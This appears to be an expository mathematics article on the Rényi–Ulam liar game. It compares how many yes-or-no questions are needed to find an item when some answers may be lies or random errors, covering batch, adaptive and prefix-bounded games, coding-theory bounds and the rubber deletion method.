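A questioner can still learn something when more than a third of the answers may be lies. Gupta and Zhang ask what share of lies lets the questioner always narrow the list to ℓ items that include the right one. For two items, the limit is 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and the odd-and-even strategy works for any share below it.

The responder's side of this result starts with seven candidates instead of three. Each question splits the seven into two groups, and the smaller has at most three candidates. If the responder always gives the answer that fits the larger group, each answer adds a lie to at most three candidates' counts, so the average lie count grows by at most 3/7 per question. Some counts may grow faster than others, so the responder needs further steps to keep three candidates within the limit. Once the candidate with the lowest count is certain to stay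 within the limit until the end, the responder can ignore it and play the three-candidate strategy on the three with the next-lowest counts.

The same reasoning for longer shortlists starts with 2^(ℓ+1) − 1 candidates. It shows that no strategy can guarantee a shortlist of ℓ items when the share reaches

1/2 − 1/(2^(ℓ+2) − 2).

This is 1/3 for one item, 3/7 for two and 7/15 (about 46.7 per cent) for three. It is unknown whether a questioner can reach 7/15. Gupta and Zhang found that the odd-and-even strategy cannot, because a responder can defeat it with any share of lies above 31/67, or about 46.3 per cent.

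### Why the limit in the batch game is one quarter

In the batch game, the questioner can withstand k lies only if every two codewords (the items' lists of true answers) differ in at least 2k + 1 of their q places. If the lie share is above one quarter, 2k + 1 is more than half of q in any long game. The questioner would then need a large set of codewords in which every two differ in more than half of their places, and no such set exists.

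A count of pairs shows why. Take any one question, and suppose that the true answer is "yes" for a of the n items. The question separates a(n − a) pairs of items, which is never more than n²/4. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all, so the average pair differs on at most

q × n/(2(n − 1))

of the q questions. For a long list this is barely more than q/2, and the closest pair cannot differ in more places than the average pair. If every two codewords must differ in at least D places, and D is more than q/2, rearranging gives n ≤ 2D/(2D − q). This is the Plotkin bound.

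Guruswami (*Elementary bounds on codes*, 2010) proves this geometrically. He represents each codeword as a vector in q-dimensional space, with coordinates of +1 and −1 scaled to give a fixed length. If two codewords differ in more than half of their places, the angle between their vectors is obtuse. Only a few vectors can have pairwise angles that all exceed 90 degrees by a fixed margin.

In a long game D is about 2rq, so the bound limits the list to about 4r/(4r − 1) items. That is 26 items for a lie share of 26 per cent and 6 for a share of 30 per cent. The limit can be slightly higher in very short games because of rounding. For example, a share of 30 per cent allows no lies in three questions, so the questioner can distinguish eight items. But for any share above one quarter, some lists are too long for the questioner to search with any number of questions.

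When the share of lies is below one quarter, the questioner can choose codewords one at a time, taking any sequence of answers that differs from every earlier choice in at least 2k + 1 places. Each choice rules out itself and every other sequence that differs from it in at most 2k places. There are S(q,2k) of these, in the notation of the previous section, so the questioner can choose at least 2^q/S(q,2k) codewords. This is the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. When 2k is a fixed share of q below one half, S(q,2k) is a tiny fraction of 2^q and the number of codewords grows exponentially with q, so the number of questions is proportional to log n.

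For a million numbers and a lie share of 10 per cent, this method guarantees that some list of 49 questions works, which is ten fewer than interval halving takes. But at 20 per cent, the same calculation requires more than 500 questions, while interval halving takes 103. According to *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* (2023), seeing the answers as they arrive raises the best achievable rate at every lie share below one third. So even at 10 per cent, some adaptive strategy needs fewer questions than the best batch in long games.

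At exactly one quarter, the questioner can still win, but barely. Rudra and Russell (2007), in *Plotkin Bound*, point to the Hadamard code, in which every two codewords differ in exactly half of their places. The questioner writes each item as m + 1 binary digits. For every subset of the first m digits, including the empty one, the questioner asks whether the number of ones in that subset plus the last digit is odd. This gives 2^m questions for 2^(m+1) items. Two items that differ only in the last digit get opposite answers to every question, and any other two items get different answers to exactly half of the questions.

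The questioner then drops one question, so the permitted number of lies rounds down. With m = 3, seven questions remain for 16 items, and a quarter of seven rounds down to one lie. Every two codewords still differ in at least three places, the minimum needed to correct one lie. For 2^20 numbers, however, m is 19 and the batch has 524,287 questions, about half as many as there are numbers. The version of the Plotkin bound for codes whose distance is exactly half their length shows that no batch can do substantially better.

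### Why the prefix rule raises the limit to one half

In the prefix-bounded game, the responder can save lies for later but, unlike in the adaptive game, cannot exceed the allowed share of lies early and make up for it with true answers later.

The proof for one third depends on such borrowing. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, 100 questions and a lie share of 40 per cent. In the adaptive game, A stays possible until it has 41 contradictions, so the questioner needs 41 questions to eliminate it. That leaves 59 questions for B and C, which can have up to 80 contradictions between them while both stay possible. In the prefix-bounded game, the first two answers must be true, because 40 per cent of one or two answers rounds down to zero. The questioner asks "Is it A?" and then "Is it B?" and knows the item after two questions.

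On a longer list, the responder can build up a stock of unused lies while the questioner is asking about other candidates. If r is below one half, the questioner can still always decide between the last two. Each question that separates them adds one contradiction to the pair's total but raises the combined number of lies allowed for them by only 2r. Since 2r is less than one, any stock of unused lies eventually runs out.

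If up to half of the answers can be lies, the responder can prevent the questioner from ever identifying the item when there are three or more to choose from. The responder's first answer places the item in the larger group, which leaves at least two candidates that no answer has contradicted. The responder then picks two of these and alternates which one its answers contradict. After i questions, the two have at most i − 1 contradictions between them, so neither has more than i/2, rounded down, and both remain possible. With only two items, the questioner wins after one question because the first answer has to be true.

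### Chips and a moving boundary

Before deciding between the last two candidates, the questioner must narrow the field from n to two without asking too many questions. Binary search can do this if the questioner repeats each question until one half is ruled out, but the responder can make each round longer than the last by a constant factor, so over log n rounds the total number of questions grows as a power of n. Aslam and Dhagat found a strategy that needs only a number of questions proportional to log n, and Spencer and Winkler independently found another.

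The coin game described earlier also models this problem, with chips in place of coins. Each item has a chip, and the chip's level is the item's lie count. After i questions, a boundary line stands at level ri, rounded down, and the questioner removes every chip beyond it. The line advances by an average of r levels per question, and the questioner has to push all but one of the chips past it.

The strategy has three stages. The numbers below are for a million items and a lie share of 40 per cent, well above the highest share any questioner can handle in the adaptive game.

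In stage 1, the questioner selects half of the chips on every level. Whatever the responder answers, half of the chips on each level move up one level and half stay. After m questions, about n × C(m,i)/2^m chips are on level i, which matches the distribution of heads in m fair coin tosses. Most chips are near level m/2, which is beyond the line because r is less than one half. The fraction still behind the line is at most 2^(−m(1 − H(r))), where H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r) is the binary entropy of r.

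By the formula, at most one chip remains behind the line after log n/(1 − H(r)) questions. The real number is higher because stacks with an odd number of chips don't divide evenly, but Aslam and Dhagat prove that this rounding adds at most one chip for each level up to the line. In the example, H(0.4) is about 0.971, so stage 1 takes 687 questions. The line is then at level 274, and at most 276 chips remain.

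In stage 2, the questioner can no longer halve each stack, because many levels may hold a single chip. Instead, the questioner lines up all the chips in order of level and selects every other one. To simplify the analysis, the questioner first shifts all the chips and the line to the right by the same distance, which changes nothing because only the gap between them matters. The questioner then has room to move the chips back to the left until there is one on each level from 0 upwards. Moving a chip left means ignoring some of the lies it would imply, which can only make the questioner's task harder. From then on, no level holds more than two chips.

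Each question moves at least nine of the 20 lowest chips up, so the sum of their levels rises by at least nine. All 20 can stay behind the line only while that sum is no more than 20 times the line's level, and this maximum rises by only 20 × 0.4 = 8 per question. The sum therefore gains at least one on the maximum with every question and eventually exceeds it. In the example, the line starts stage 2 at level 550 at most, so the gap is no more than 20 × 550 = 11,000, and after at most 11,000 questions no more than 20 chips remain. For other lie shares r, the same argument uses a group of 4/(1 − 2r) chips, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the list.

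Stage 3 uses the binary search with repetition that was too slow for the full list. The questioner moves the remaining chips back to level 0, selects half of them, and repeats the same question until one half has crossed the line. The other half becomes the stack for the next round.

Let l be the distance from the stack to the line when a round begins. The responder can make the round last up to 2l/(1 − 2r) questions, or 10l in the example, by contradicting both halves about equally, but the surviving half then ends up right next to the line, with almost no lies left. Alternatively, the responder can contradict only the half that will be eliminated. The round is then short and the surviving half does not move, but the line advances until it is l/(1 − r) levels ahead, which is five thirds of the original distance in the example. The distance cannot grow by more than this in one round.

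If the distance grew this way over log n rounds, the game would become too long. But with 20 chips there are only five rounds, however long the original list was, so the distance and the number of questions grow by no more than a fixed factor. The line's distance at the start of stage 3 is proportional to log n, so the length of the whole game is also proportional to log n.

That factor is so large that, if every stage takes as long as the proof allows, finding one number in a million takes nearly half a million questions when up to 40 per cent of the answers can be lies. Aslam and Dhagat were concerned with how the number of questions grows with the length of the list, and it only about doubles for a list of a trillion.

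## Does it matter which questions may be asked, and when?

The thresholds of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 apply to a questioner who may ask about any set of items. With simpler questions, the questioner may be unable to search a long list, even when few answers are lies. The table, derived from results of Dhagat and colleagues, gives the longest list a questioner can search in a long game when up to 10 per cent of the answers may be lies.

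| Questions | Batch | Adaptive | Prefix-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit ("Is the third binary digit 1?") | 32 items | 512 items | No limit |
| Comparison ("Is it smaller than y?") | 6 items | No limit | No limit |
| Membership ("Is it in this set?") | No limit | No limit | No limit |

### Questions about single digits

A questioner limited to digit questions can't improve on the two repetition methods described earlier. With Q questions and at most k lies, where k is rQ rounded down, the longest list has

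- 2^(Q/(2k + 1)) items in the batch game
- 2^((Q − k)/(k + 1)) items in the adaptive game

with both exponents rounded down. Because k grows in step with Q, the exponents level off near 1/(2r) and 1/r − 1. For a lie share of 10 per cent these are 5 and 9, which give the 32 and 512 items in the table.

The responder wins on longer lists by giving conflicting answers about the digit that the questioner tests least. Suppose the numbers have ten binary digits and the questioner submits a batch of 100 questions, so the responder may lie ten times. At least one digit comes up in no more than ten questions. The responder answers "yes" to half of the questions about that digit and "no" to everything else. Zero then fits the answers with at most five lies, and so does the number whose only 1 is in that digit. A longer batch does not help the questioner, because the number of permitted lies grows with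 it.

In the adaptive game, the responder can keep saying "no" without knowing which digit the questioner will neglect. The questioner can rule out a 1 in a given digit only after hearing "no" about it k + 1 times. For ten digits that takes 10(k + 1) questions, which is more than Q when k is a tenth of Q rounded down. With fewer digits, the questioner may come close to finishing. The responder then starts saying "yes" about the last digit that is still short of k + 1 answers, which can delay the questioner by another k questions.

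### Combining several digits in one question

Two numbers may differ in only one binary digit, and then only a question involving that digit can tell them apart. A question that depends on several digits at once avoids this weakness. The interval-halving strategy uses such questions. For numbers from 0 to 7, "Is it in 4–5?" asks whether the first digit is 1 and the second is 0. Dhagat and colleagues observe that joining digit questions with "and" is enough to search lists of any length in the adaptive game, up to the full threshold of 1/3.

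They add that exclusive-or questions are better still. An exclusive-or question, the kind behind the Hadamard code, asks whether an odd number of the digits in some selection are 1. Two different numbers get opposite answers whenever the selection includes an odd number of the digits in which they differ. This is true of exactly half of all possible selections, so a well-chosen batch can separate every pair of numbers in about half of its questions. The Plotkin bound allows little more than that when there are many numbers. "And" questions do worse in a batch because the true answer to most of them is "no" for nearly every number.

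With one lie and a million numbers, a batch of twenty questions about binary digits and five exclusive-or questions is enough. The exclusive-or questions serve as checks, and the questioner assigns each digit to a different combination of at least two of them. There are 26 such combinations, enough for all twenty digits. A lie about a digit makes exactly the checks that include it fail, and a lie about a check makes only that check fail, so the pattern of failures reveals the lie. This is a shortened version of the Hamming code, one of the first error-correcting codes, and its 25 questions equal the minimum for the adaptive game.

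### Comparison questions

In a batch, comparison questions are even weaker than digit questions. Only one comparison, "Is it smaller than 42?", separates 41 from 42, and the same holds for every other pair of neighbours. The questioner therefore has to ask each of the n − 1 comparisons 2k + 1 times, which is almost three million questions for a million numbers and one lie. When the responder may lie in a share r of the answers, the longest list the questioner can search has about 1/(2r) + 1 items.

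The adaptive game is very different, because the questioner can choose each comparison based on earlier answers. Dhagat and colleagues modify interval halving to use comparisons. One comparison fixes only one end of an interval, so the questioner needs two answers to place the number inside it. When a contradiction appears, the questioner may have to discard four answers instead of three, and the simplest version of the strategy works only when the share of lies, r, is below 1/4. That version needs 2(M + 1)/(1 − 4r) questions for numbers with M binary digits.

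To handle a lie share r of up to 1/3, the questioner confirms each interval about 2/(1 − 3r) times before halving it. Most contradictions then waste at most three answers, but the number of questions rises to 8M/(1 − 3r)². For a million numbers and a lie share of 20 per cent, this formula gives 1,000 questions, while the simpler strategy needs 210, so the extra confirmations are worthwhile only when the share is above 1/4 or very close to it.

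*A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues, 2018) reduces the larger figure by almost two thirds. The questioner starts by giving every number the same weight, and divides a number's weight by a fixed factor whenever an answer contradicts it. Each question is the comparison that splits the total weight most evenly. If a single number holds more than a third of the weight, there may be no even split, so the questioner asks the comparisons on either side of that number in turn. This takes at most 4 ln n/(1 − 3r)² questions, or about 345 in the example.

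They also study questions with three possible answers, in which the questioner names a number on an ordered list and the responder says whether the item is lower, higher or equal. Allowing these questions raises the threshold in the adaptive game from 1/3 to 1/2. In the impossibility proof for 1/3, the responder always had an answer consistent with two of the three candidates. But if the questioner names the middle candidate, the true answer is different for each of the three, so every reply contradicts at least two of them. For a list of n numbers and a lie share of r, the questioner needs at most log n/(1 − H(r)) questions, where H is the binary entropy. For a million numbers, that is under 40 questions when the lie share is 10 per cent and under 700 when it is 40 per cent.

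In the prefix-bounded game, binary search with repeated questions uses only comparisons. Aslam and Dhagat showed that, for a list of n items and any share of lies r below 1/2, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n^x, where x = log₂(1/(1 − r)). For example, x is about 0.15 when r is 10 per cent and 0.74 when r is 40 per cent. Since x is always below 1, the number of questions grows more slowly than the list. Dereniowski and colleagues credit Ryan Borgstrom and Rao Kosaraju with a better method, from 1993, that needs only on the order of log n comparisons.

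The repetition method also works with digit questions, because each digit splits the list in half. The rules allow lies only gradually, so the responder can no longer use the whole game's lies on one digit. That is why digit questions have no limit in the last column of the table.

### Small sets and unions of intervals

Fraknói, Márton and colleagues (2021), in *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries*, limit the size of the sets instead of their form. Their example is a laboratory that has to find one infected person by testing pooled samples, with at most s samples in a pool and at most k wrong results in all. If n is large enough compared with s and k, the minimum number of tests is

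(k + 1)n/s, rounded down, − 1 + log(s + m), rounded up,

where m is the remainder when (k + 1)n is divided by s. For 1,000 people and pools of ten, that is 103 tests without errors, 203 with one error and 303 with two. A laboratory that could pool any number of samples would need 10 tests without errors and 14 with one.

As with digit questions, the responder can do well by repeatedly saying "no". To clear a person, the laboratory needs k + 1 negative results from pools that include their sample, and each test covers at most s people. Allowing for one more error therefore adds at least n/s tests (rounded down), compared with only about log log n when the sets are unrestricted. If the errors are a share r of all results, the laboratory can't handle many more than s/r people, however many tests it runs. For pools of ten and a share of 10 per cent, the limit is around 100 people.

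Unrestricted membership questions can take a long time to state. Specifying an arbitrary set of 20-digit binary numbers takes 2^20 bits, about a million, while a set made up of four intervals takes only 160 bits, enough for its eight endpoints. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* therefore studies how many intervals per question are enough to match the volume bound, apart from a finite number of exceptional list lengths. One interval is enough for one lie, although single comparisons are not, and two intervals are enough for two lies. For three lies, the paper reduces the number from ten, the best earlier result, to four.

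The proof arranges the numbers in a ring. Candidates with the same lie count form a few unbroken arcs, twelve in all, and the questioner chooses each set so that the ring keeps this structure after either answer. For larger lie budgets, the number of intervals known to be enough grows with the square of k. Ferdinando Cicalese, one of the paper's two authors, had earlier conjectured that a number proportional to k would be enough.

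### Two batches for a fixed number of lies

If the lie budget stays fixed as the list grows, the questioner loses very little by asking the questions in two batches. *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel* (Dumitriu and Spencer, 2005) shows that the longest searchable list is as long as in the adaptive game, apart from a factor that approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. This surprised Dumitriu and Spencer, who had expected the restriction to shorten the list considerably.

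The questioner asks nearly all the questions in the first batch, without guarding against lies. The second batch needs only about k log q questions, where q is the total number of questions. After the first batch, most of the remaining candidates have a lie count of k, so the responder could not lie again if one of them were the item. The second batch therefore has to reserve only one sequence of answers for each of these candidates. Candidates with lower lie counts require more sequences, but there are too few of them to matter in a long game.

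With a million numbers and two lies, the first batch is the twenty digit questions. This leaves 211 candidates with a total weight of 436, as in the adaptive strategy described earlier, and nine questions remain. The questioner then fixes all nine before hearing any of their answers, by giving each candidate its own list of nine true answers. A candidate's weight is the number of answer sequences it uses up, so together the candidates need 436 of the 512 possible sequences. A shortened Hamming code can place the twenty candidates with a lie count of 1 so that no two candidates share a sequence. Two batches therefore take 29 questions, the same as the adaptive minimum.

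Ahlswede and colleagues extended the two-batch result to games in which some lies count more than others toward the responder's limit. In long games, two batches again do as well as full adaptivity. Vorobyev, Lebedev and colleagues proved in *Correcting one error in channels with feedback* (2023) that three batches match the adaptive game exactly when only one lie is allowed. Dumitriu and Spencer left open whether even one batch is enough in long games for any fixed number of lies, though they felt "(mildly)" that their results pointed that way.

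### How little feedback is enough for a fixed share of lies

When the number of lies grows with the number of questions, asking all the questions in one batch is clearly worse than choosing them adaptively, since the threshold for the fraction of lies is 1/4 instead of 1/3. Gupta and colleagues asked how much feedback it takes to close this gap. On a noisy channel, the receiver gives feedback by telling the sender what to transmit next, which amounts to choosing a new question. They measured both how often the receiver has to send feedback and how many bits it takes.

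Very little feedback is enough. For any lie share below 1/3, some strategy needs only a fixed number of batches, however long the list is. Its total number of questions is proportional to M, the number of binary digits in each item. The feedback takes a number of bits proportional to log M, so squaring the length of the list adds only a constant number of bits. Earlier deterministic methods that reached 1/3 needed at least two thirds as many bits of feedback as there were answers.

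The saving comes from how the receiver refers to candidates. Naming one in full takes M bits, but to distinguish a handful of leading candidates, the receiver only has to point out a few digits where they differ, and specifying each digit's position takes about log M bits.

The strategy starts with an ordinary error-correcting code in which every two items differ in about half of the answers. All but a few candidates can soon be correct only if nearly half of the answers were lies, but the responder can keep that share to a quarter for each of three candidates. The combined lie count for those three then rises by only three quarters per question, and the questioner needs it to rise by one.

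Once these three are well ahead of the rest, the questioner sorts all the items into groups, using a few digits that put the leading candidates in different groups. The questioner then ranks the groups by lie count and asks questions in threes. The true answers are "no, yes, yes" for items in the lowest-ranked group, "yes, no, yes" for those in groups of even rank and "yes, yes, no" for those in the other groups. Three "yes" replies add one lie for each of the three leaders, and any other set of replies adds more than three lies in total. The combined count therefore rises by at least one per question on average, even though the questioner fixes many of these questions in advance. The full strategy also uses different codewords within the lowest-ranked group, so that the candidates further behind keep accumulating lies. When only two candidates remain, the questioner picks a digit in which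 they differ and asks about it for the rest of the game.

### Why the questioner cannot manage with less

Gupta and colleagues also proved that any strategy that tolerates a fixed share of lies above 1/4 needs a number of feedback bits at least proportional to log M. With B bits, the receiver can send only 2^B feedback messages. For any two items, the responder can answer as if the first were correct until it would have used all its lies if the second were correct, and then answer as if the second were correct. The proof labels each pair with the feedback message that these answers lead the receiver to send.

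If B is too small, there are so few labels that in some large group of items, every pair must have the same label. This follows from Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that appear in any sufficiently large structure. Within that group, the feedback is effectively fixed in advance, so the questions form a single batch. For the questioning strategy to survive the responder's attack, every two items in the group would have to differ in clearly more than half of the answers, which the Plotkin bound rules out for a large group.

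Feedback too short to raise the threshold can still save questions. According to *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback*, a fixed number of feedback bits, however long the game, leaves the threshold at 1/4. But when up to about 8 per cent of answers are lies, it allows rates as close as desired to the best rate with unlimited feedback, though closer rates need more bits.

The number of batches matters too. If it is fixed, the tolerable share of lies stays below 1/3 by a definite amount. Suppose there are two batches, with feedback between them. The responder can make the first batch uninformative by giving the same answers whatever the item is, and then needs lies in a quarter of the second. Or the responder can keep three candidates possible with lies in a quarter of the first batch, and then use the three-candidate strategy, which takes lies in a third of the second. The first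 attack needs fewer lies when the first batch is short, and the second when it is long. Both need the same number when the first batch contains a tenth of the questions, so a responder who may lie in slightly more than 32.5 per cent of the answers always wins on a long list.

The true limit for two batches is still unknown. Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound in *Round-Vs-Resilience Tradeoffs for Binary Feedback Channels* and showed that a strategy can reach it only if a conjecture about dividing weighted graphs into two parts is true.

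### When the feedback is unreliable as well

All of these results assume that the sender receives the feedback correctly, which in the game means that the responder always hears the question as the questioner asked it. Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *A New Upper Bound on the Maximal Error Resilience*, study a channel where an adversary can flip bits sent in both directions, up to a given fraction of the total.

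The adversary has two obvious attacks. It can leave the feedback alone and flip a third of the sender's bits, as in the adaptive game. Or it can flip half of the feedback bits, which makes the feedback look random, and a quarter of the sender's bits, as in the batch game. If feedback makes up one seventh of all the bits, both attacks require flipping 2/7 of the total, or about 28.6 per cent. With any other proportion, one of them requires a smaller share. Gupta and Zhang lowered this limit to 13/47, or about 27.7 per cent, by letting the adversary change tactics partway through. The best scheme they cite tolerates a share of only 1/4 + 0.00001, so unreliable feedback is known to help, but the proven gain is tiny.

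## How much more harm do chosen lies do than random errors?

In a long adaptive game, chosen lies do no more harm than random errors until they make up about 19 per cent of the answers. Above that rate, chosen lies require more questions than random errors do, and once they reach one third, no number of questions is enough. With random errors at any rate below one half, the questioner can still identify the item with as much confidence as desired, though never with certainty.

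### Searching through random errors

Suppose each answer is false with probability p, independently of the others. The questioner can then identify one of n items with high probability in about

log n / (1 − H(p))

questions, where H(p) is again the binary entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with logarithms to base 2. H(p) measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is true. It is 0 when p is 0, and it is 1 when p is one half and the answers carry no information. At 10 per cent, H(p) is 0.469, so each answer provides 0.531 bits. Identifying one of a million items takes 19.9 bits, or about 38 such answers.

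*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes the natural strategy, which works like the previous section's weighting method for chosen lies, with probabilities as the weights. Every item starts with probability 1/n. After each answer, the questioner multiplies the probabilities of the items that agree with it by 2(1 − p) and the others by 2p. When p is 10 per cent, these factors are 1.8 and 0.2.

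The right item agrees with nine answers in ten, so the logarithm of its probability rises by an average of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.531 per question. For the probability to rise from one in a million to nearly 1, its logarithm has to rise by 19.9, which again takes about 38 questions.

Comparison questions are enough for this, but here too one number may be so probable that no comparison splits the probability evenly. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, handle this by repeating the same comparison for a while and setting aside a few awkward numbers for a short final search. They also found a flaw in an earlier proof by Ben-Or and Hassidim, which treated the answers to all questions about one part of the list as independent, although earlier answers determine which questions the questioner asks there.

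When errors are random, a questioner who fixes a well-chosen batch of membership questions in advance does as well, to leading order, as one who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. This is because feedback does not raise the capacity of a channel with random errors.

### The price of confidence

The formula log n/(1 − H(p)) leaves out δ, the probability of failure the questioner will accept. The simplest way to keep the probability of failure within δ is to repeat every question and take the majority answer. Gu, Li and Xu (2026) note in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* that if a search takes R truthful answers, repeating each question a number of times proportional to log R is enough. To search a million numbers with an error rate of 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the questioner can ask each of twenty comparisons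 11 times, for a total of 220 questions.

Updating probabilities is much cheaper. In 1974 Burnashev and Zigangirov found a method that, if all items are equally likely, needs an average of at most

(log n + log(1/δ) + log((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p))

comparisons. In the same example, that is about 56. If the questioner must fix the number of comparisons in advance, Dereniowski and colleagues proved that

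(log n + O(√(log n × log(1/δ))) + O(log(1/δ))) / (1 − H(p))

are enough. The square-root term allows for an unlucky run of errors, which a questioner who can prolong the game would simply wait out.

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, settled how the average number of comparisons depends on δ. Up to a factor that approaches 1 as the list grows, the minimum is

(1 − δ) × log n/(1 − H(p)) + 2 log(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p)).

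The first term is the number of questions needed to find the number, and the second is the number needed to check it. The factor of 2 is there because confirming that the number is 42 requires being sure both that it is at least 42 and that it is less than 43. Each answer to one of these questions changes the odds by a factor of (1 − p)/p, or nine when p is 10 per cent, and true answers outnumber false ones by an average of 1 − 2p per question. In the example, the formula gives about 42 questions for a failure probability of 1 per cent and about 53 for one in a million, so making failure 10,000 times less likely adds only about 11 questions.

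The factor 1 − δ comes from a trick of no practical value. A questioner who may fail with probability δ can give up immediately in almost a fraction δ of games, which lowers the average number of questions. Gretta and Price call their version "SillyBayesianScreeningSearch". They also proved that the trick cannot shorten the remaining games. For a fixed error rate and a long list, any strategy that succeeds with probability 1 − δ uses almost log n/(1 − H(p)) questions or more with probability nearly 1 − δ.

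### The curve for chosen lies

If the responder chooses the errors and may lie in a share r of the answers, the volume bound gives the same formula. The bound requires n × S(q,rq) to be at most 2^q, and in a long game S(q,rq) is roughly 2^(qH(r)). The questioner therefore needs at least log n/(1 − H(r)) questions, to leading order. Random errors give the same count because nearly all random patterns contain about pq errors, and there are roughly 2^(qH(p)) such patterns.

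The difference is that a questioner facing chosen lies can reach this limit only when r is small. The highest rate in the adaptive game is

- 1 − H(r), if r is at most 1/(3 + √5), or about 0.191
- (1 − 3r) × log((1 + √5)/2), if r is between that value and 1/3.

The second part is a straight line that falls to zero at one third. The number (1 + √5)/2 is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and its logarithm is 0.694. The line is tangent to the curve where they meet, at a rate of about 0.296.

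According to *How to apply the rubber method for channels with feedback* (Deppe, Maringer and Lebedev, 2020), Berlekamp showed in the 1960s that no strategy can do better than this curve and found a strategy that reaches the straight part. Zigangirov showed in 1976 that the questioner can reach the curved part too.

### How two "no" answers delete a lie

In 2005, Ahlswede, Deppe and Lebedev published a simpler strategy for the straight part. They called it the rubber method, after the rubber that erases pencil marks. The questioner assigns each item a string of 0s and 1s with no two 0s in a row, so 00 can serve as a signal to delete something.

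The questioner then builds a record of the string by repeatedly asking, "Is the record correct so far, and is the next digit 1?" A "yes" adds a 1 to the record and a "no" adds a 0. Once the record contains a mistake, the true answer is always "no", so truthful answers soon produce two 0s in a row. The questioner then deletes both 0s and the digit before them. The questioner treats the string as continuing with 1s after its last real digit for the rest of the game.

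*A Practical Coding Scheme for the BSC with Feedback* (Wu and Wagner, 2021) gives the string 011010 as an example. Suppose the first two answers are true, so the record is 01, and the responder then lies about the third digit, so the record becomes 010. Because the record is now wrong, the true answer to the next question is "no", which makes the record 0100. The questioner then deletes the last three digits and asks about the second digit again. The lie has wasted three questions, because the questioner also loses the correct answer before it and the "no" that exposed it.

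Each deletion removes at most three answers, and at least one of them is a lie, because truthful answers alone would never produce 00. A lie that stays in the record does less damage, because at most one true answer can follow it before the next lie, or the record would contain 00. The method therefore recovers a string of L digits despite k lies whenever the number of questions is at least L + 3k.

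To find how long the strings must be, we count the permitted ones of each length. A permitted string starts either with 1, followed by any permitted string one digit shorter, or with 01, followed by any permitted string two digits shorter. The number of strings of each length is therefore the sum of the numbers for the two previous lengths, which gives the Fibonacci sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. Each extra digit multiplies the number of strings by about 1.618, so it carries 0.694 bits instead of a full bit. If a share r of the q answers are lies, about q(1 − 3r) questions are left for the string, and the rate is (1 − 3r) × 0.694, as on Berlekamp's line.

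A million items need strings of 29 digits, because there are only 832,040 permitted strings of 28 digits but 1,346,269 of 29. The method then takes 29 + 3k questions when the responder may lie up to k times. For one lie it takes 32 questions, seven more than Pelc's minimum of 25, but each further lie adds only three. When up to 30 per cent of the answers may be lies, 263 questions are enough, compared with 410 for interval halving, because the responder may lie 78 times and 29 + 3 × 78 = 263.

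No strategy can get below the line because Berlekamp proved that, with three or more items, each extra lie requires at least three more questions. This result is known as the translation bound. Under the volume bound, an extra lie adds fewer questions as lies become more common: about 3.7 when the lie share is 10 per cent, exactly 3 at 19.1 per cent, where the line begins, and 2.5 at 30 per cent. Above 19.1 per cent, the translation bound is therefore the stricter limit, and the number of questions rises by three for each lie, as it does in the deletion method.

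The questioner can also use a longer deletion signal. If only three 0s in a row are forbidden, each digit carries 0.879 bits, but each lie wastes up to four questions. If four are forbidden, each digit carries 0.947 bits and each lie wastes up to five. Wu and Wagner show that each version matches 1 − H(r) at exactly one lie share, about 8.0 per cent for three 0s and 3.6 per cent for four. Between such points, the deletion method falls slightly short of 1 − H(r). For example, with a million items and a lie share of 10 per cent, to leading order the version with three 0s takes about 37.8 questions and the best possible strategy takes 37.5.

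### Question counts for a million items

The table applies the two leading-order formulas to a million items, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| False answers | Random errors | Chosen lies, adaptive game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 38 |
| 19% | 67 | 67 |
| 25% | 106 | 115 |
| 30% | 168 | 287 |
| 33% | 234 | 2,871 |
| 40% | 686 | No number is enough |

When 25 per cent of answers are false, the questioner needs about 9 per cent more questions to overcome chosen lies than random errors. Chosen lies require 1.7 times as many questions as random errors at 30 per cent, and 12 times as many at 33 per cent. Between one third and one half, the questioner can overcome only random errors, unless the rules also limit the responder's share of lies at every point in the game. Random errors also require many questions near one half, with the formula giving about 69,000 at 49 per cent.

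These figures are asymptotic and can be well off for a list of this size. The column for random errors leaves out the extra questions needed for confidence, which raised the count from 38 to 56 in the earlier example. The column for chosen lies ignores rounding and smaller terms, which can help the questioner. A lie share of 10 per cent allows only two lies in 29 questions, and 29 questions are enough to handle two lies, so the questioner can win with nine fewer questions than the table lists. Rounding also explains why the deletion method needs only 263 questions at 30 per cent, when the table lists 287.

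Chosen lies do the same harm as random errors when up to 19 per cent of answers are false, but only if the questioner can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers. In the batch game, where all the questions are fixed in advance, chosen lies do more harm than random errors whatever the share of false answers.

### Thirty questions about three items

A small game shows how choosing the errors helps the responder. The game has three items, and the questioner asks "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and "Is it C?" ten times each. The responder may lie in ten of the 30 answers (one third) and says "no" every time.

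If the item is A, the ten answers about A are lies and the other twenty are true. The same is true of B and C, so every item fits the answers with exactly ten lies, and the questioner has learned nothing. A different set of questions wouldn't have guaranteed success either, because a responder with ten lies can keep at least two of the three candidates possible for 31 questions.

Suppose instead that each answer is false with probability one third. A game still has ten false answers on average, but they can fall anywhere. The item with the most "yes" answers implies the fewest errors, so the questioner picks that item, breaking ties at random. If the item is A, it gets an average of 6.7 "yes" answers, while B and C get 3.3 each.

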